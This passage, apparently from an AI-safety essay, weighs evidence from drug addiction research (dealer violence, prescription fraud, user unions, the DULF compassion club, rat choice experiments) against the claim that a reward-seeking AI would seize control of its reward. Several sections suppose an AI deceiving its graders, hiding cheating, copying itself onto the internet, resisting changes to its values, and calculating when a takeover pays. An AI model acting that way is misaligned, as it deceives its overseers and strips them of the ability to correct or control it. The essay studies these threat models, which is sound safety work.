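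A drug user who starts dealing gets access to the supply by making himself useful to someone higher up in the trade. Byrnes similarly expects a reward-seeking AI to do what earns it button presses for as long as it can't reach the button. The user-dealer still doesn't control the supply, because he depends on a supplier, to whom he may now also owe money.

He also has new chances to cheat. Street dealers often receive drugs on credit and must bring back a fixed sum. Some use the drugs themselves or spend the takings, which Goldstein's subjects called "messing up the money". A supplier may excuse a small shortfall if the dealer has a good reason. In one heroin operation, almost everyone was short, including the lieutenant who supervised the six street dealers. The supplier and two of his men took the lieutenant for a drive and spotted one of the dealers. They beat the dealer with iron pipes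 and drove the car over his legs, and the supplier then told the lieutenant to run the operation more tightly.

When a drug user or a supplier uses force to dominate someone else, it is often the supplier. British police and researchers call it "cuckooing" when dealers take over a vulnerable person's home, often a customer's, and sell from it. This is the reverse of the argument about AI, in which the dependent party takes control.

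### What drug-related violence is usually about

Violence is common among people dependent on drugs, even if they don't commonly take over the supply. Edward Preble studied 78 heroin addicts in East Harlem in the 1960s and went back about fifteen years later. By then 28 had died, 11 of them by homicide.

Goldstein divided drug-related violence into three kinds. Psychopharmacological violence comes from a drug's effects on the mind or from the irritability of withdrawal. Economic-compulsive violence happens when a user commits a crime such as robbery to pay for an expensive habit. Systemic violence comes from the way the illegal trade works, and includes turf wars between dealers, punishment of staff who steal, robberies of dealers, and attacks on people who sell fake drugs.

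A user's attack on a supplier to keep the drugs coming could be classed as either economic-compulsive or systemic violence. In 1985 Goldstein had the impression that systemic violence was the most common kind, but he had no figures. For *Crack and Homicide in New York City, 1988* (1989), he and three colleagues gave detectives a form to fill in during their investigations and then interviewed them about the cases. They classed 218 of 414 homicides as drug-related. Of those 218, about three-quarters were systemic and only 8, or about 4%, were economic-compulsive.

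The exact shares don't generalize well. In the same group's study of 1984 homicides in the rest of New York State, 59% of the drug-related ones were psychopharmacological, compared with 14% in the city in 1988. Goldstein suggests several possible reasons for the gap. New York City had refused to open its 1984 files, so the earlier study covered only roughly 300 killings in smaller cities, towns and rural areas. The police had kept those records for other purposes, and crack had not yet arrived. In both studies, alcohol was the main drug in about 95% of the psychopharmacological cases, so most of that violence had nothing to do with access to an illegal drug. Economic-compulsive violence was rare in every study the group did.

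A 2004 survey of American prisoners gives some independent support. Christopher Mumola and Jennifer Karberg reported in *Drug Use and Dependence, State and Federal Prisoners, 2004* (2006) that 30% of people in state prisons for property crimes said they had committed the crime to get money for drugs, compared with about 10% of those there for violent crimes. The figure for violent crimes is not negligible, but it covers robberies and assaults of every sort, and few of the victims would have been suppliers.

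Systemic violence includes fights over who controls a drug market, so it could conceal the takeovers that the critics say don't happen. Goldstein explains these fights as commercial competition. While a new drug is spreading fast, dealers can barely meet the demand and have little reason to bother each other. Once the number of new users levels off, a dealer who wants to grow has to invade another dealer's territory. The resulting violence is a struggle for control of a supply, but its motive is profit. Profit and addiction can't be fully separated as motives, because many dealers also use what they sell, and nobody can say how much of a user-dealer's ambition comes from his own habit.

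Customers do sometimes kill their suppliers. Goldstein retells the story of Sylvester, a 16-year-old in Brooklyn who had sold marijuana to a group of teenagers. They thought it was poor quality and demanded their money back. In the fight that followed, one of them stabbed him to death, and they got neither a refund nor better marijuana. In his later article, Goldstein suggests that a good deal of this violence is about saving face, and that the same people might have reacted just as badly to being cheated at cards. The attack on Sylvester is more like the pigeons' attacks on their neighbour when the food stopped than like the behaviour of Cotra's Alex.

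Evidence about withdrawal slightly weakens the critics' case. Heroin-using prostitutes told Goldstein that they preferred to talk a client out of his money. When withdrawal made them too irritable for that, they might attack the client, take his money and buy enough heroin to feel normal. Intense need did push them into violence, but they attacked clients and still paid their dealers.

All these numbers rest on what the police knew, which was often wrong. Goldstein interviewed many people whose attackers had been punishing them for a debt or for selling fake drugs. Those who had to explain their injuries to the police all said they had been robbed. It is also unclear whether drugs caused the violence, since a heroin user who robs people may have been robbing people before he tried heroin. Collins (1990), in *Summary Thoughts About Drugs and Violence*, argued that Goldstein's scheme needed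 to include various other risk factors.

### Taking drugs by force or fraud

Robbing a dealer is the most direct way to use force against a supplier, and Goldstein calls it a common cause of violence in the drug world. One of his subjects and two friends held up a neighbourhood social club that was a distribution centre for narcotics. The three robbers faced about fifteen people, shot one employee and beat several others. A victim recognised one of the robbers, who was later shot dead in the street.

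Richard Wright and Scott Decker interviewed 86 armed robbers in St Louis for *Armed Robbers in Action* (1997). Most of those who robbed people on the street said they usually chose victims who were breaking the law themselves. Drug dealers were a favourite target because they carry cash and drugs and can't easily go to the police, which also means there is no reliable count of these robberies. It isn't known how many of the robbers were dependent on drugs and robbed their own regular dealer. They had good reasons not to, since the dealer knew who they were and they would soon need to buy from him again.

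Pharmacists report robberies to the police, so the figures are better. The US Drug Enforcement Administration counted 380 armed robberies of pharmacies in 2006 and 686 in 2010, as dependence on prescription painkillers spread. The country had about 60,000 pharmacies, so the 2010 rate was a little over one robbery per 100 pharmacies. That is low compared with the number of people who wanted the pills, but there were still far too many robberies to ignore.

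A few people dependent on drugs have attacked and even killed their suppliers. In June 2011 David Laffer, who was abusing painkillers along with his wife, shot dead a pharmacist, a 17-year-old assistant and two customers at a pharmacy in Medford, on Long Island. He fled with thousands of pills but made no attempt to hold the pharmacy or control its future deliveries.

Fraud is much more common than armed robbery. Douglas McDonald and Kenneth Carlson, in *Estimating the Prevalence of Opioid Diversion by "Doctor Shoppers" in the United States* (2013), searched pharmacy records from 2008 for people getting opioid painkillers from many doctors at once. They estimated that an extreme group of 135,000 people, or 0.7% of everyone who bought these drugs, had obtained an average of 32 prescriptions each from ten different prescribers. Some were presumably selling the pills, and a few may have been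 seriously ill people with chaotic medical care, so this is not a count of addicts.

Forged prescriptions are harder to measure because pharmacies file good forgeries as real prescriptions, and only the clumsy ones reach the police. Doctors who become addicted can write themselves real prescriptions instead. Forgery and doctor-shopping both leave the supplier in control and work only if the supplier doesn't find out. Of everything addicts do, they are the closest to Cotra's scenario in which Alex alters the logs before the judges see them.

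### Patients who want more of their medicine

Street users buy their drugs in a violent trade, so it is hard to tell how much of their behaviour comes from wanting the drug and how much from the people they have to deal with. Patients with a rare complication of Parkinson's disease help separate the two, because they get their drug from a doctor.

Parkinson's disease destroys brain cells that make dopamine. The brain turns the main treatment, levodopa, into dopamine, and other drugs imitate dopamine's effects. *Hedonistic homeostatic dysregulation in patients with Parkinson's disease on dopamine replacement therapies* (Gavin Giovannoni and colleagues, 2000) described 15 patients who had come to take far more of these medicines than they needed in order to move. Andrew Evans and Andrew Lees reviewed the condition, now better known as dopamine dysregulation syndrome, in *Dopamine dysregulation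 syndrome in Parkinson's disease* (2004).

These patients asked for higher doses even when they were moving well and the drug was already causing severe involuntary writhing. They hoarded tablets, got them from more than one source and resisted any cut in the dose. When a doctor reduced it, they became low, anxious and irritable. Over time the extra medicine damaged their work and family lives, and some had manic episodes.

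So people will secretly protect their supply of a reward even if they haven't learned how from a black market. Hoarding is especially good evidence of this, because a patient who stores tablets in case his doctor cuts the dose has realised that someone else controls the drug and may reduce it, and is preparing for that. None of Olds's rats did anything like that. But people with Parkinson's disease also have an ordinary reason to keep spare tablets, because running out can leave them unable to move. Giovannoni and colleagues tried to allow for this by making the diagnosis only if the patient was taking more than the symptoms required.

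A sample of fifteen is too small to show how often patients threaten doctors. The proposed diagnostic criteria mention fights and violent behaviour, alongside lost jobs and family arguments, as signs of harm to the patient's life, not as ways of getting medicine. Many of the patients would also have been too unwell to intimidate anyone. Most people who take these drugs never develop the syndrome, and estimates from specialist clinics put the share who do at about 3 or 4%.

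### Drug users' unions

A single user has little influence over a health service or a government, so some users have organised. Dutch heroin users began forming unions around 1980, under the name Junkiebond ("junkie union"). They pressed for better terms for methadone, the substitute opioid that clinics hand out, and for a say in policies that affected them. A pharmacist in central Amsterdam stopped selling syringes to drug users while hepatitis B was spreading through shared needles. In response, the local Junkiebond arranged for the city's health service to deliver clean syringes in bulk, and in 1984 the union began exchanging them for used ones. This was one of the first needle exchanges anywhere.

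The Vancouver Area Network of Drug Users (VANDU) started in the late 1990s, during an epidemic of HIV and overdoses in the city's Downtown Eastside. Its members protested at city hall, patrolled alleys to help people who had overdosed, and opened unofficial supervised injection sites. Insite, the first legal supervised injection site in North America, opened in the city in 2003 after VANDU and several other groups had campaigned for it. The regional health authority gave VANDU money, so part of the state was helping to pay for a campaign against state policies.

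A smaller Vancouver group had a more direct interest in its supplier. *Telling our stories* (Boyd, Murray and MacPherson, 2017) describes an association of former patients from the city's two trials of prescribed heroin. Participants from the first trial founded it in 2011, and it still met weekly when Boyd and colleagues wrote about it. Its members had received a legal supply only for the length of a research project, and they responded to losing it by holding meetings and becoming activists.

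Unions like these use persuasion to defend access to drugs and to the things that make drug use safer. They have mostly won clean needles, safe places to inject and more humane treatment, which do more to keep people alive than to increase anyone's supply. Their members are the users who are well enough to attend meetings, so the unions shouldn't be taken as evidence of what the most desperate users want.

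### A club that ran its own supply

The Drug User Liberation Front (DULF), also in Vancouver, went further and replaced the dealer. In August 2021 it asked the federal health minister for permission to buy heroin, cocaine and methamphetamine, test them and sell them to a closed group. Mondaq's *The DULF Case* explains that DULF first planned to get the drugs from legitimate pharmaceutical companies, with the dark web (websites that hide their users' identities) as a fallback. Health Canada, the federal health department, refused the request almost a year later.

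DULF opened its "compassion club" anyway in August 2022. Lee (2026) describes how it worked in *B.C. Court Strikes Down Canada’s “Possession for the Purpose of Trafficking” Offence*. DULF bought drugs on the dark web with donors' money, had university laboratories check them for fentanyl and other contaminants, labelled them and sold them at cost. Members had to be over 18 and already using the drugs they bought. The club had 47 members, according to Gamage (2026) in *DULF Founders’ Drug Law Charter Challenge Ends*.

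The club operated openly. The province provided a free storefront, and the regional health authority agreed to pay up to $200,000 a year for drug checking and overdose prevention, but not for the drugs. The police knew what DULF was selling and, in the judge's words, "had turned a blind eye". In September 2023, The Economist ran an article about the club. Pierre Poilievre, who led the federal opposition, objected to public money going to "illegal drug dealers", and the province had the funding and the lease withdrawn. On 25 October, six days before the club was due to close, police raided it and arrested its founders, Eris Nyx and Jeremy Kalicum.

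The evidence that the club helped its members is encouraging but limited. Lee writes that no overdoses in its first year involved drugs it had supplied. For *Qualitative findings from North America’s first drug compassion club* (2024), Bowles, Nyx and colleagues interviewed 16 members, none of whom reported overdosing on the club's drugs. Those interviewed said their health had improved and described trust between members, founders and staff. However, both founders co-wrote the paper, and people who have found a safe supplier have good reason to speak well of it. DULF also published a study of overdose rates, with favourable results. At the trial, Gamage reports, the prosecutor said that one limited study was not enough to prove that the club worked. Nyx had already acknowledged the study's limitations. Justice Catherine Murray replied that this was the whole point, because the law kept DULF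 from doing a better study.

Murray convicted both founders in November 2025 of possessing drugs for the purpose of trafficking, but they then challenged the law itself. On 29 September 2026 she ruled that the offence was unconstitutional and stayed the convictions (Greer, 2026, *B.C. tosses trafficking convictions against Vancouver compassion club founders*). She found that the club had reduced harm without endangering the public, and that the exemption DULF had asked for was never really available. She refused the Crown's request to limit the ruling to heroin, cocaine and methamphetamine (Western Standard, *Judge stays DULF convictions, finds drug trafficking ban unlawful*). The old law stays in force for six months so that Parliament can respond. The Crown had 30 days to appeal, and DJ Larkin of the Canadian Drug Policy Coalition told reporters that they suspected it would (Narcity, *Charges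 thrown out in ‘landmark’ decision on DULF’s constitutional challenge*).

DULF is probably the closest recorded example of drug users taking over their own supply, but it bypassed local dealers rather than trying to control them. It still depended on anonymous sellers further up the chain, and on a state that could close it in one morning. When the state did close it, the founders went to court. DULF was also not purely a case of addicts acting for themselves. Shamess (2026), in *DULF constitutional challenge keeps sentencing on hold in B.C. trafficking case*, describes it as a coalition of drug users' organisations and concerned community members. It invited the authorities to look at its work because it wanted to stop people dying and to change the law, and needed publicity to do so. Someone who only wanted a steady supply of heroin would hardly have done that.

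### How much of the critics' claim holds up

Users cheat their bosses, deceive doctors, hoard, steal and lobby, and a few rob or kill, so the critics are wrong if they mean that addicts simply leave their supply to other people. There is good evidence from several decades and several countries that these things happen and that the non-violent ones are ordinary. How often they happen is much less certain, because nearly all the studies start with people who were in trouble, in treatment, in prison or on the street, and miss users who hold down a job and quietly pay a dealer.

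Users seem rarely to gain lasting control over a supplier. None of the research on street users, patients or unions shows a regular pattern of customers seizing a dealer's business or holding a doctor captive to keep the drug coming. If this happened often, ethnographers who spent years among heroin users would surely have noticed, and newspapers would have reported it. But nobody counts attempts at control the way criminologists count killings and robberies, and cases within families are probably missed. A man who bullies his mother into paying for his heroin for ten years is dominating someone his supply depends on, yet he may never appear in any crime figures. Liem and Moeller also argue in *Revisiting Goldstein's Drugs‑Violence Nexus* that synthetic drugs and online sales have changed drug-related violence so much that Goldstein's framework needs expanding, and most of the best fieldwork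 predates those changes.

The critics are also wrong to assume that addicts want their drug about as badly as anyone can want anything, because many don't, or don't for long. *Probability and predictors of remission from life-time nicotine, alcohol, cannabis or cocaine dependence* (Lopez-Quintero et al., 2011) used a large American household survey to estimate that half of the people who had been dependent on cocaine were no longer dependent about five years after it began. For alcohol it took about 14 years, and for nicotine about 26. Household surveys leave out people who are in prison or homeless, so recovery is probably slower than these figures suggest. Even so, someone who is on the way to giving up cocaine has little reason to fight a dealer for control of the supply, and that person's restraint is almost no evidence of how a system that would go on wanting its reward indefinitely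 would behave.

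## What reward-seekers want, and what competes with it

Someone trying to give up cocaine may still crave it every evening. She wants the drug, but we can infer little from that about what she would do to her dealer. Saying that an AI "wants reward" is just as vague. Cotra's three readings of the phrase all concerned how an AI's work is scored. More broadly, a reward-seeker might aim at the reward signal itself, a cue that comes just before it, the state it produces, or something in the world that usually leads to it.

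Reward-seekers with different aims can have very different reasons to control a supplier. A man who takes heroin mainly to keep withdrawal away can get relief from a methadone clinic, so his dealer is replaceable. If he takes it to get through his shifts at work, an easier job might do as well. An AI that aims at the sight of a person pressing a button has a use for the button and perhaps for the person. One that aims at correct proofs would want control of the scoring system only to stop people from using it to change the AI's aims.

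The LessWrong post *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes target states, which an agent's decisions steer towards, from success metrics, which a learning process uses to judge what the agent did. Reward is a success metric for every system that learns from it. The argument for takeover works only if reward, or something close to it, also becomes a target state.

### How a button press comes to seem good

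Byrnes expects an AI with a reward button to want the press itself, because of how learning assigns credit for a reward. A standard method is temporal-difference learning, which many neuroscientists think resembles what the brain's dopamine system does. The learner keeps an estimate, V, of how much reward tends to follow each situation. After every step it works out how wrong the last estimate was:

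δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward that has just arrived, V(next) is the estimate for the situation that follows, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The learner then corrects the old estimate by a fraction α of the error, the learning rate:

V(now) ← V(now) + αδ

Suppose an AI sees a person press the button and immediately receives a reward of 1, with nothing after that. Let α be 0.5, and ignore discounting. Before the first press, V is 0, so the error is 1 and V rises to 0.5. At the second press, the error is 0.5 and V rises to 0.75. The third press raises V to 0.875, and each further press closes half of the remaining gap to 1. Events that lead to the press also gain value. If the AI now sees the person walk towards the button, the walk brings no reward, but it leads to a press valued at 0.875, so the estimate for the walk rises from 0 to about 0.44.

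Now suppose the developers add a click that sounds with every press. The AI adds its estimates for the two cues, 0.875 for the press and 0 for the click, so the error is only 0.125. Each estimate rises by half of that, to 0.9375 for the press and 0.0625 for the click. They now add up to 1, so the AI has nothing more to learn. If the click had been there from the first press, each estimate would have ended up at 0.5. Psychologists call it blocking when earlier learning about one cue limits learning about another in this way. Leon Kamin demonstrated it in the 1960s with rats that had learned to expect a shock after a noise. When he added a light to the noise, they learned almost nothing about the light.

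The AI is therefore very likely to credit its reward to a visible press, which is easy to notice, comes immediately before the reward, and never fails to bring it. Byrnes says in *Reward button alignment* that the AI needs to see the press, perhaps on a video feed, and that any other source of reward, such as built-in curiosity, has to be weaker. He compares the first few presses to a single delicious meal, which is enough to send someone back to a restaurant. He also insists that wanting the press is different from wanting reward, just as a hungry person can want to eat without caring about the brain signal that eating sets off. Either desire could lead the AI to try to seize the button.

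### Cookies, clouds and cigarettes

Byrnes reached this view by arguing with himself. He began by imagining a machine that gives you a delicious cookie whenever something arbitrary happens, such as a wispy cloud passing overhead. You would want the cookies without coming to love wispy clouds, and if you could open the machine and take the cookies with no bad consequences, you would. By analogy, an AI that earns reward by being helpful would stop being helpful as soon as it could take the reward directly.

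He then gave a thought experiment that suggests the opposite. Someone has secretly put a device in your brain's reward system and is watching you through a one-way mirror. They activate the device by remote control whenever you look at a wispy cloud, so you come to enjoy looking at wispy clouds. If they then told you this, you wouldn't immediately stop enjoying the clouds, and you might feel no urge to grab the remote control.

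The stories differ because the cookie comes visibly between the cloud and the reward, and it gets most of the credit. Byrnes conceded that this is all the cookie story shows. He also gave up a stronger claim, that an AI that had explored every option would want only reward. If charging its batteries in a certain way always brought the most reward, it might want to charge them that way for its own sake. Nobody could tell from its behaviour whether it wanted the charging or the reward until it had a chance to get the reward without the charging.

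Byrnes also imagines a smoker who becomes certain that e-cigarettes would satisfy her in every way that cigarettes do, and would be cheaper and healthier. She might still not switch, because one of the things she values may be smoking an actual cigarette, which an e-cigarette can't supply. Byrnes first assumed that she would switch, and took this as a sign that people will happily swap their usual source of reward for a more direct one. The same mistaken reasoning would imply, as Bach claimed, that Bostrom's paperclip-making AI would settle for the feeling of having paperclips.

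If a visible button causes the trouble, developers could hide it. In one version in Byrnes's *Reward button alignment*, the AI sends an email, the developers pause it while they read and score the email, and the reward arrives as they restart it. To the AI, sending a good email would just feel satisfying. Byrnes still expects this to go badly, because the graders make mistakes. If an AI cheats on 10 jobs out of 100 and the graders catch 6 of them, "I did the job" predicts the reward correctly 96 times, while "I seemed to do the job" predicts it correctly all 100 times. Training gradually favors the better predictor, so the AI learns to care about seeming to do the job and not getting caught. Byrnes thinks such an AI would want to sneak a copy of itself onto the internet to gather money and power, though he doesn't claim to know what it would use them for.

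This is a plausible account of how learning could go wrong, but it concerns a kind of AI that nobody has built. It also depends on the AI noticing the pattern in the graders' mistakes, and on "seeming to do the job" generalizing to something as drastic as escape.

### Turner's case that training does not produce a desire for reward

Alex Turner, who works on AI safety, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward is a poor guess at what a trained AI will want. He suggests replacing the word "reward", which sounds like something pleasant, with "cognition-updater". In his example, a person presses a button each time a robot puts some trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever computations the robot was running at the time, presumably ones about trash, arms and cans. The robot may later understand exactly what the button does, but pressing it would only strengthen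 the robot's tendency to press it again, and nothing in its past has taught it to want that.

Cotra's story relied on the fact that training selects for high reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for anything that goes along with high reward. If a system gets reward only when it reaches a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around, training selects for reaching red things exactly as much as for getting reward. He adds that evolution selected our ancestors for spreading their genes, but produced people who care about friends, food and dogs.

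Some learning methods are mathematically proven to eventually find the behaviour with the highest reward. Turner points out that if such a proof applied to you, the high value of cocaine on the other side of the world would spread backwards, step by step, to wherever you are now, and you would set off to get it. The proofs assume that the learner tries everything, which would soon destroy a real robot.

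This is a good answer to anyone who thinks reward-seeking follows from the definition of reinforcement learning. It is weaker as a prediction, and Turner makes large concessions about people. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. In a footnote, he supposes that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry. He accepts that some people value reward strongly, and he regards them as the best remaining evidence that an AI might too.

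Turner and Byrnes disagree less than they seem to. Turner later added a note that his essay is about methods that adjust an AI's behaviour directly, not ones where the AI plans using a learned estimate of value. Byrnes is writing about AIs that plan. In the comments under *Reward button alignment*, he says they are both right, because Turner denies that an AI will necessarily want the button, while he himself claims only that developers could make it want the button if they tried.

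Turner has also withdrawn an argument that relied on a system learning to care about its tasks long before it had any idea what reward was, as children do. Language models are trained on text about reward, and about AIs that seek it, before their reward training starts, so they may already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. He now considers a reward-seeking AI more likely than he did in 2022, although he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce one spontaneously.

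### Why most people leave heroin alone

Most adults have heard that heroin feels extremely good, but very few seek it out. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes explains that people judge a plan by what they have already learned to value. The drug could change those values, but only after they have taken it. Someone who cares about her children can foresee that addiction would make her care about them less, so she never takes the first dose. Some people who are already addicted change what they will find rewarding. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and someone addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blocks the drugs' effects.

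Turner thinks an AI would avoid its reward button for the same reason, provided developers keep the button away from it until it can understand what pressing the button would do, much as parents keep cocaine away from a baby. Byrnes is less hopeful because taking heroin for the first time is a distinct act that people can recognize and refuse, while an AI that starts by flattering its graders may move on to misleading them in steps too small to notice. It may also take the first of those steps before it can look ahead at all.

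Heroin isn't a clean test of this kind of foresight, because people also avoid it for fear of prison, disease and what their friends would think. And people who have never wanted heroin don't show us how people behave once they want it badly. They help us judge whether an AI would become a reward-seeker, but not whether a reward-seeker would fight for control of its reward.

This comparison also gives anyone who finds Turner's picture reassuring a reason to worry. A person who would never touch heroin would fight hard to stop someone from injecting her with it, and an AI could be in a similar position, because developers update it whether or not it wants its values to change. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, says in a note to *Reward is not the optimization target* that an AI would probably want control of the button just to stop people from changing its values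 in ways it would reject. He classes this as seeking power rather than reward, which is fair, but the developers would lose control of the button either way. The good behaviour of rats and addicts is not evidence about whether an AI would have this motive.

### Are addicts pursuing a goal at all?

Animals can't report what they are after, but psychologists can test it. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then made some rats ill after they ate the food they had earned, and others ill after they ate the free food. When the rats could press the lever again, but got no food from it, those that had come to dislike the earned food pressed less than the others. Pressing had never brought them food they disliked, so they must have been pressing with that particular food in mind.

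Psychologists call this test outcome devaluation, and they call behaviour that passes it goal-directed. If an animal keeps pressing for something it no longer wants, the pressing is a habit, triggered by the situation regardless of the result. *Dorsal Striatal Circuits for Habits, Compulsions and Addictions* describes habits as inflexible and requiring little computation, while goal-directed action takes more effort and adapts to changes.

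In 2005 Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins proposed that drug use begins as a goal-directed choice, then becomes a habit and finally a compulsion. If addicts mostly act from habit, their peaceful behaviour is weak evidence for the critics, because a habit has no aim that would give an addict a reason to plot against a dealer. An AI that plans would be very different from an addict acting from habit.

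*Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect* (Hogarth, 2020) reviews the evidence and concludes that the habit theory, which holds that addicts seek drugs out of habit rather than to reach a goal, doesn't explain addiction well. The theory has real support from rats. In the four experiments that Hogarth considers most compelling, rats kept working for a drug after researchers had devalued it, but worked less for devalued food. However, nearly all such results come from experiments in which rats have one lever at a time. When rats have two levers that bring different rewards, their drug-seeking generally stays goal-directed. Even rats with the habit cut back once the lever gives them the devalued drug. Human drug users can choose among different rewards and normally do get the drug, so their situation is closer to the one in which the habit disappears.

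Researchers have also run the test on people. In a typical version, smokers choose between points for tobacco and points for chocolate, smoke until they have had enough, and then choose again without finding out what they have won. Hogarth counted 11 tests of this general kind, whose participants included smokers, drinkers and cocaine users. In eight, drug users, or the more dependent among them, were no more habitual than the other participants. In the other three, the people who seemed habitual also understood less well which actions led to which outcomes, so they may simply have been paying less attention.

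Hogarth thinks people choose drugs for what they expect to get from them, especially when they feel bad. In one experiment, smokers who had just smoked as much as they wanted chose tobacco less often if the researchers had put them in a good mood, and more often if their mood had worsened.

Not everyone accepts that habit and compulsion matter so little. Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues (2024), in *Does compulsion explain addiction?*, argued that the animal-based idea of compulsion fits human patients badly. Ersche (2024) defended the habit theory against them in *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction*, and Heinz's group continued the argument in *Habitual Drug Intake Is Hard to Change* (2025). The human tests currently favour Hogarth, though. This helps the critics because it means that many addicts choose and plan, so their restraint needs an explanation. The tests also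 suggest that a person who wants to stop feeling wretched has what she wanted once she feels all right, and so has little to gain from owning the whole supply.

Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge drew another distinction in 1993, between wanting and liking. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine won't seek food, yet they still lick their lips when researchers put sugar in their mouths. Robinson and Berridge suggested that repeated drug use makes the brain's wanting system oversensitive to anything connected with the drug, so craving can grow while the pleasure stays the same or fades. This craving is strongest when a syringe or a familiar street corner is in view, which would make it a poor basis for a long campaign against a supplier. Cue-driven craving probably doesn't fully explain addiction, since Hogarth notes that people's reactions to drug cues don't reliably track how dependent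 they are. The distinction also applies to the button example, where V plays the role of wanting and nothing in the calculation corresponds to enjoyment, so an AI could pursue presses relentlessly without enjoying them.

### Sugar, company and cocaine

The evidence closest to the popular story of rats pressing a lever until they die comes from drugs, not electrodes. In 1985 Michael Bozarth and Roy Wise let rats inject themselves with cocaine or heroin around the clock for 30 days. The rats on cocaine stopped grooming and lost up to 47% of their body weight, and 90% of them died. The rats on heroin generally kept themselves clean and held their weight, but 36% of them died.

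Rats behave very differently when they can choose something else. Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007), in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, gave rats eight choices a day between a lever that delivered an injection of cocaine and one that gave them 20 seconds at a spout of water sweetened with calorie-free saccharin. The rats tried each lever twice before choosing, so they knew what each one gave. By the second day they clearly preferred the sweet water, and by the end 94% of them preferred it.

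The researchers tried to reverse this preference in several ways. They raised the dose of cocaine sixfold, to half the amount that causes convulsions, and the rats still chose saccharin. Delaying the saccharin by up to 18 seconds reduced the preference slightly, while raising the number of presses required for either reward to eight increased it. The researchers also gave 11 rats cocaine for six hours a day over about three weeks, until their daily intake had more than tripled. None of the 11 preferred cocaine when saccharin became available.

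A follow-up, *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* (2010), found the same preference in rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty, though a few preferred cocaine. Monkeys may be different. Lenoir and colleagues acknowledge that most monkeys in earlier studies chose high doses of cocaine over dry food, even while losing a lot of weight, and that in one study every monkey chose the highest dose over a sugar pellet.

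Company can compete with drugs too. In 2018 Marco Venniro and colleagues let rats choose between a drug (heroin or methamphetamine) and about a minute with another rat. The rats, including those with the most addiction-like behaviour, overwhelmingly chose the other rat. *What does a dollar mean to you?* describes a later experiment by Venniro's group with cocaine, in which every rat chose company every time unless the researchers delayed it long enough or punished the rat for choosing it. Rats living in groups also took less cocaine if their cagemates had never had any, according to *Friend of the Devil*. El Rawas and Venniro (2022) add in *The Double Facets of Social Behavior in Drug Addiction* that stress and peer pressure increase drug use.

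Social contact may activate some of the same brain systems as the electrodes did. *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* (2026) identified the brain cells that became active when rats met young companions, and found that rats would work to have those cells switched on.

The best-known experiment of this kind is Rat Park. In the late 1970s, Bruce Alexander and colleagues in Vancouver built an enclosure with about 200 times the floor area of a standard cage and filled it with rats of both sexes and things to play with. These rats drank much less of a sweetened morphine solution than rats living alone in cages. The result has not held up well. Bruce Petrie tried to repeat it in the 1990s and couldn't, and he suspected that differences between strains of rat were partly responsible. The choice experiments are much better evidence that other rewards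 compete with drugs.

*Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models* concludes that the vast majority of animals turn away from drugs when they have broader choices. It also mentions some early exceptions, including chimpanzees that S. D. S. Spragg had made dependent on morphine around 1940. When they were due for a dose, they chose a box containing a syringe over one containing fruit. They also understood that the experimenter supplied their reward, and they tugged him towards the room where he gave the injections.

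These findings weaken the critics' first premise. A typical rat wants cocaine intensely when its cage contains nothing better, but less than it wants sweet water or the company of another rat. Because it wants several things, and cocaine is often not what it wants most, it isn't an example of a pure reward-seeker restraining itself. The critics could use the same findings to make a different and perhaps better argument, that a reward-seeker with other things to enjoy is less likely to go to extremes for any one of them.

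### The wish to stop, and whether an AI would have one

People with addictions often wish they didn't want the drug. In the US National Health Interview Survey of 2015, 68% of adult smokers said they would like to quit and 55% had tried in the past year, but only about 7% had recently succeeded. The woman who stimulated her thalamus all day also begged others to restrict her access to the stimulator. Someone in this state may ask the supplier to take more control, which is the opposite of what Cotra expects from Alex.

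A commenter on *Reward button alignment* objected that a clever AI might come to see its craving for button presses as foreign to everything else it cares about, and work to get rid of it. Byrnes replied that addicts want to quit because they have many other innate drives, and that he instructs developers to turn off the AI's other drives before introducing the button. If the button still works after that, no other drive competes with it. He compares the AI's state to severe depression, in which music, friends and curiosity all lose their appeal.

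He gives a similar answer to the worry that the AI might come to want the wrong thing. If it came to like red buttons in general, it would press one, get no reward, feel let down and learn that only the real button works. This depends on the AI learning continuously, as people do. If the developers stop training it before they put it to work, it will keep any mistaken idea of what is good.

Another commenter doubted that, even then, the AI would continue to want only presses. While learning to predict presses, it might also come to value things that often lead to them, such as knowledge and resources, and it might decide on reflection to keep those values. That would be a reply to Byrnes, but not a reassuring one, because an AI that values resources for their own sake has one more reason to take them.

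The more practical reply is that developers don't normally strip an AI of everything except a craving for reward. Most leading systems today first learn to imitate huge amounts of human writing. Byrnes accepts in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that they pick up human habits of kindness this way, and that their niceness is some real evidence of how they will behave. He worries about future systems that learn mainly from their own experience of reward. He thinks more than 95% of people have inborn drives that make them care about others and about following norms, and nobody knows how to write those drives into a reward function. He expects an AI without them to cooperate only as long as cooperating benefits it. He also sees small but growing amounts of callous behaviour in language models as developers train them more heavily on reward.

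Competing motives could strongly affect whether a system fights for control of its reward. In the earlier made-up example, a system expected 90 from people, 100 from seizing control and 0 from a failed attempt, so it needed a 90% chance of success. Suppose it also values its good relations with people at 5, and would lose them by trying to seize control. Cooperation is now worth 95, so it needs a 95% chance. If it values those relations at 30, cooperation is worth 120, and even certain success would not be worth it. A motive deters a takeover only if the takeover would frustrate it. Curiosity wouldn't, because an AI could still satisfy it afterwards and might have better equipment for doing so.

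## Planning ahead for future reward

Even a system that didn't care about people would have to work to gain control of its reward, and would benefit only later. So would someone dependent on heroin who wanted to take over a dealer's business. Whether either would do the work depends on two abilities that the objection tends to treat as one: solving problems to get the next reward, and caring about reward that is months or years away. A man who has to find money for heroin by noon, and manages it every day for ten years, is very good at the first, but he may never save money for even a few days ahead.

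### Cocaine behind a puzzle

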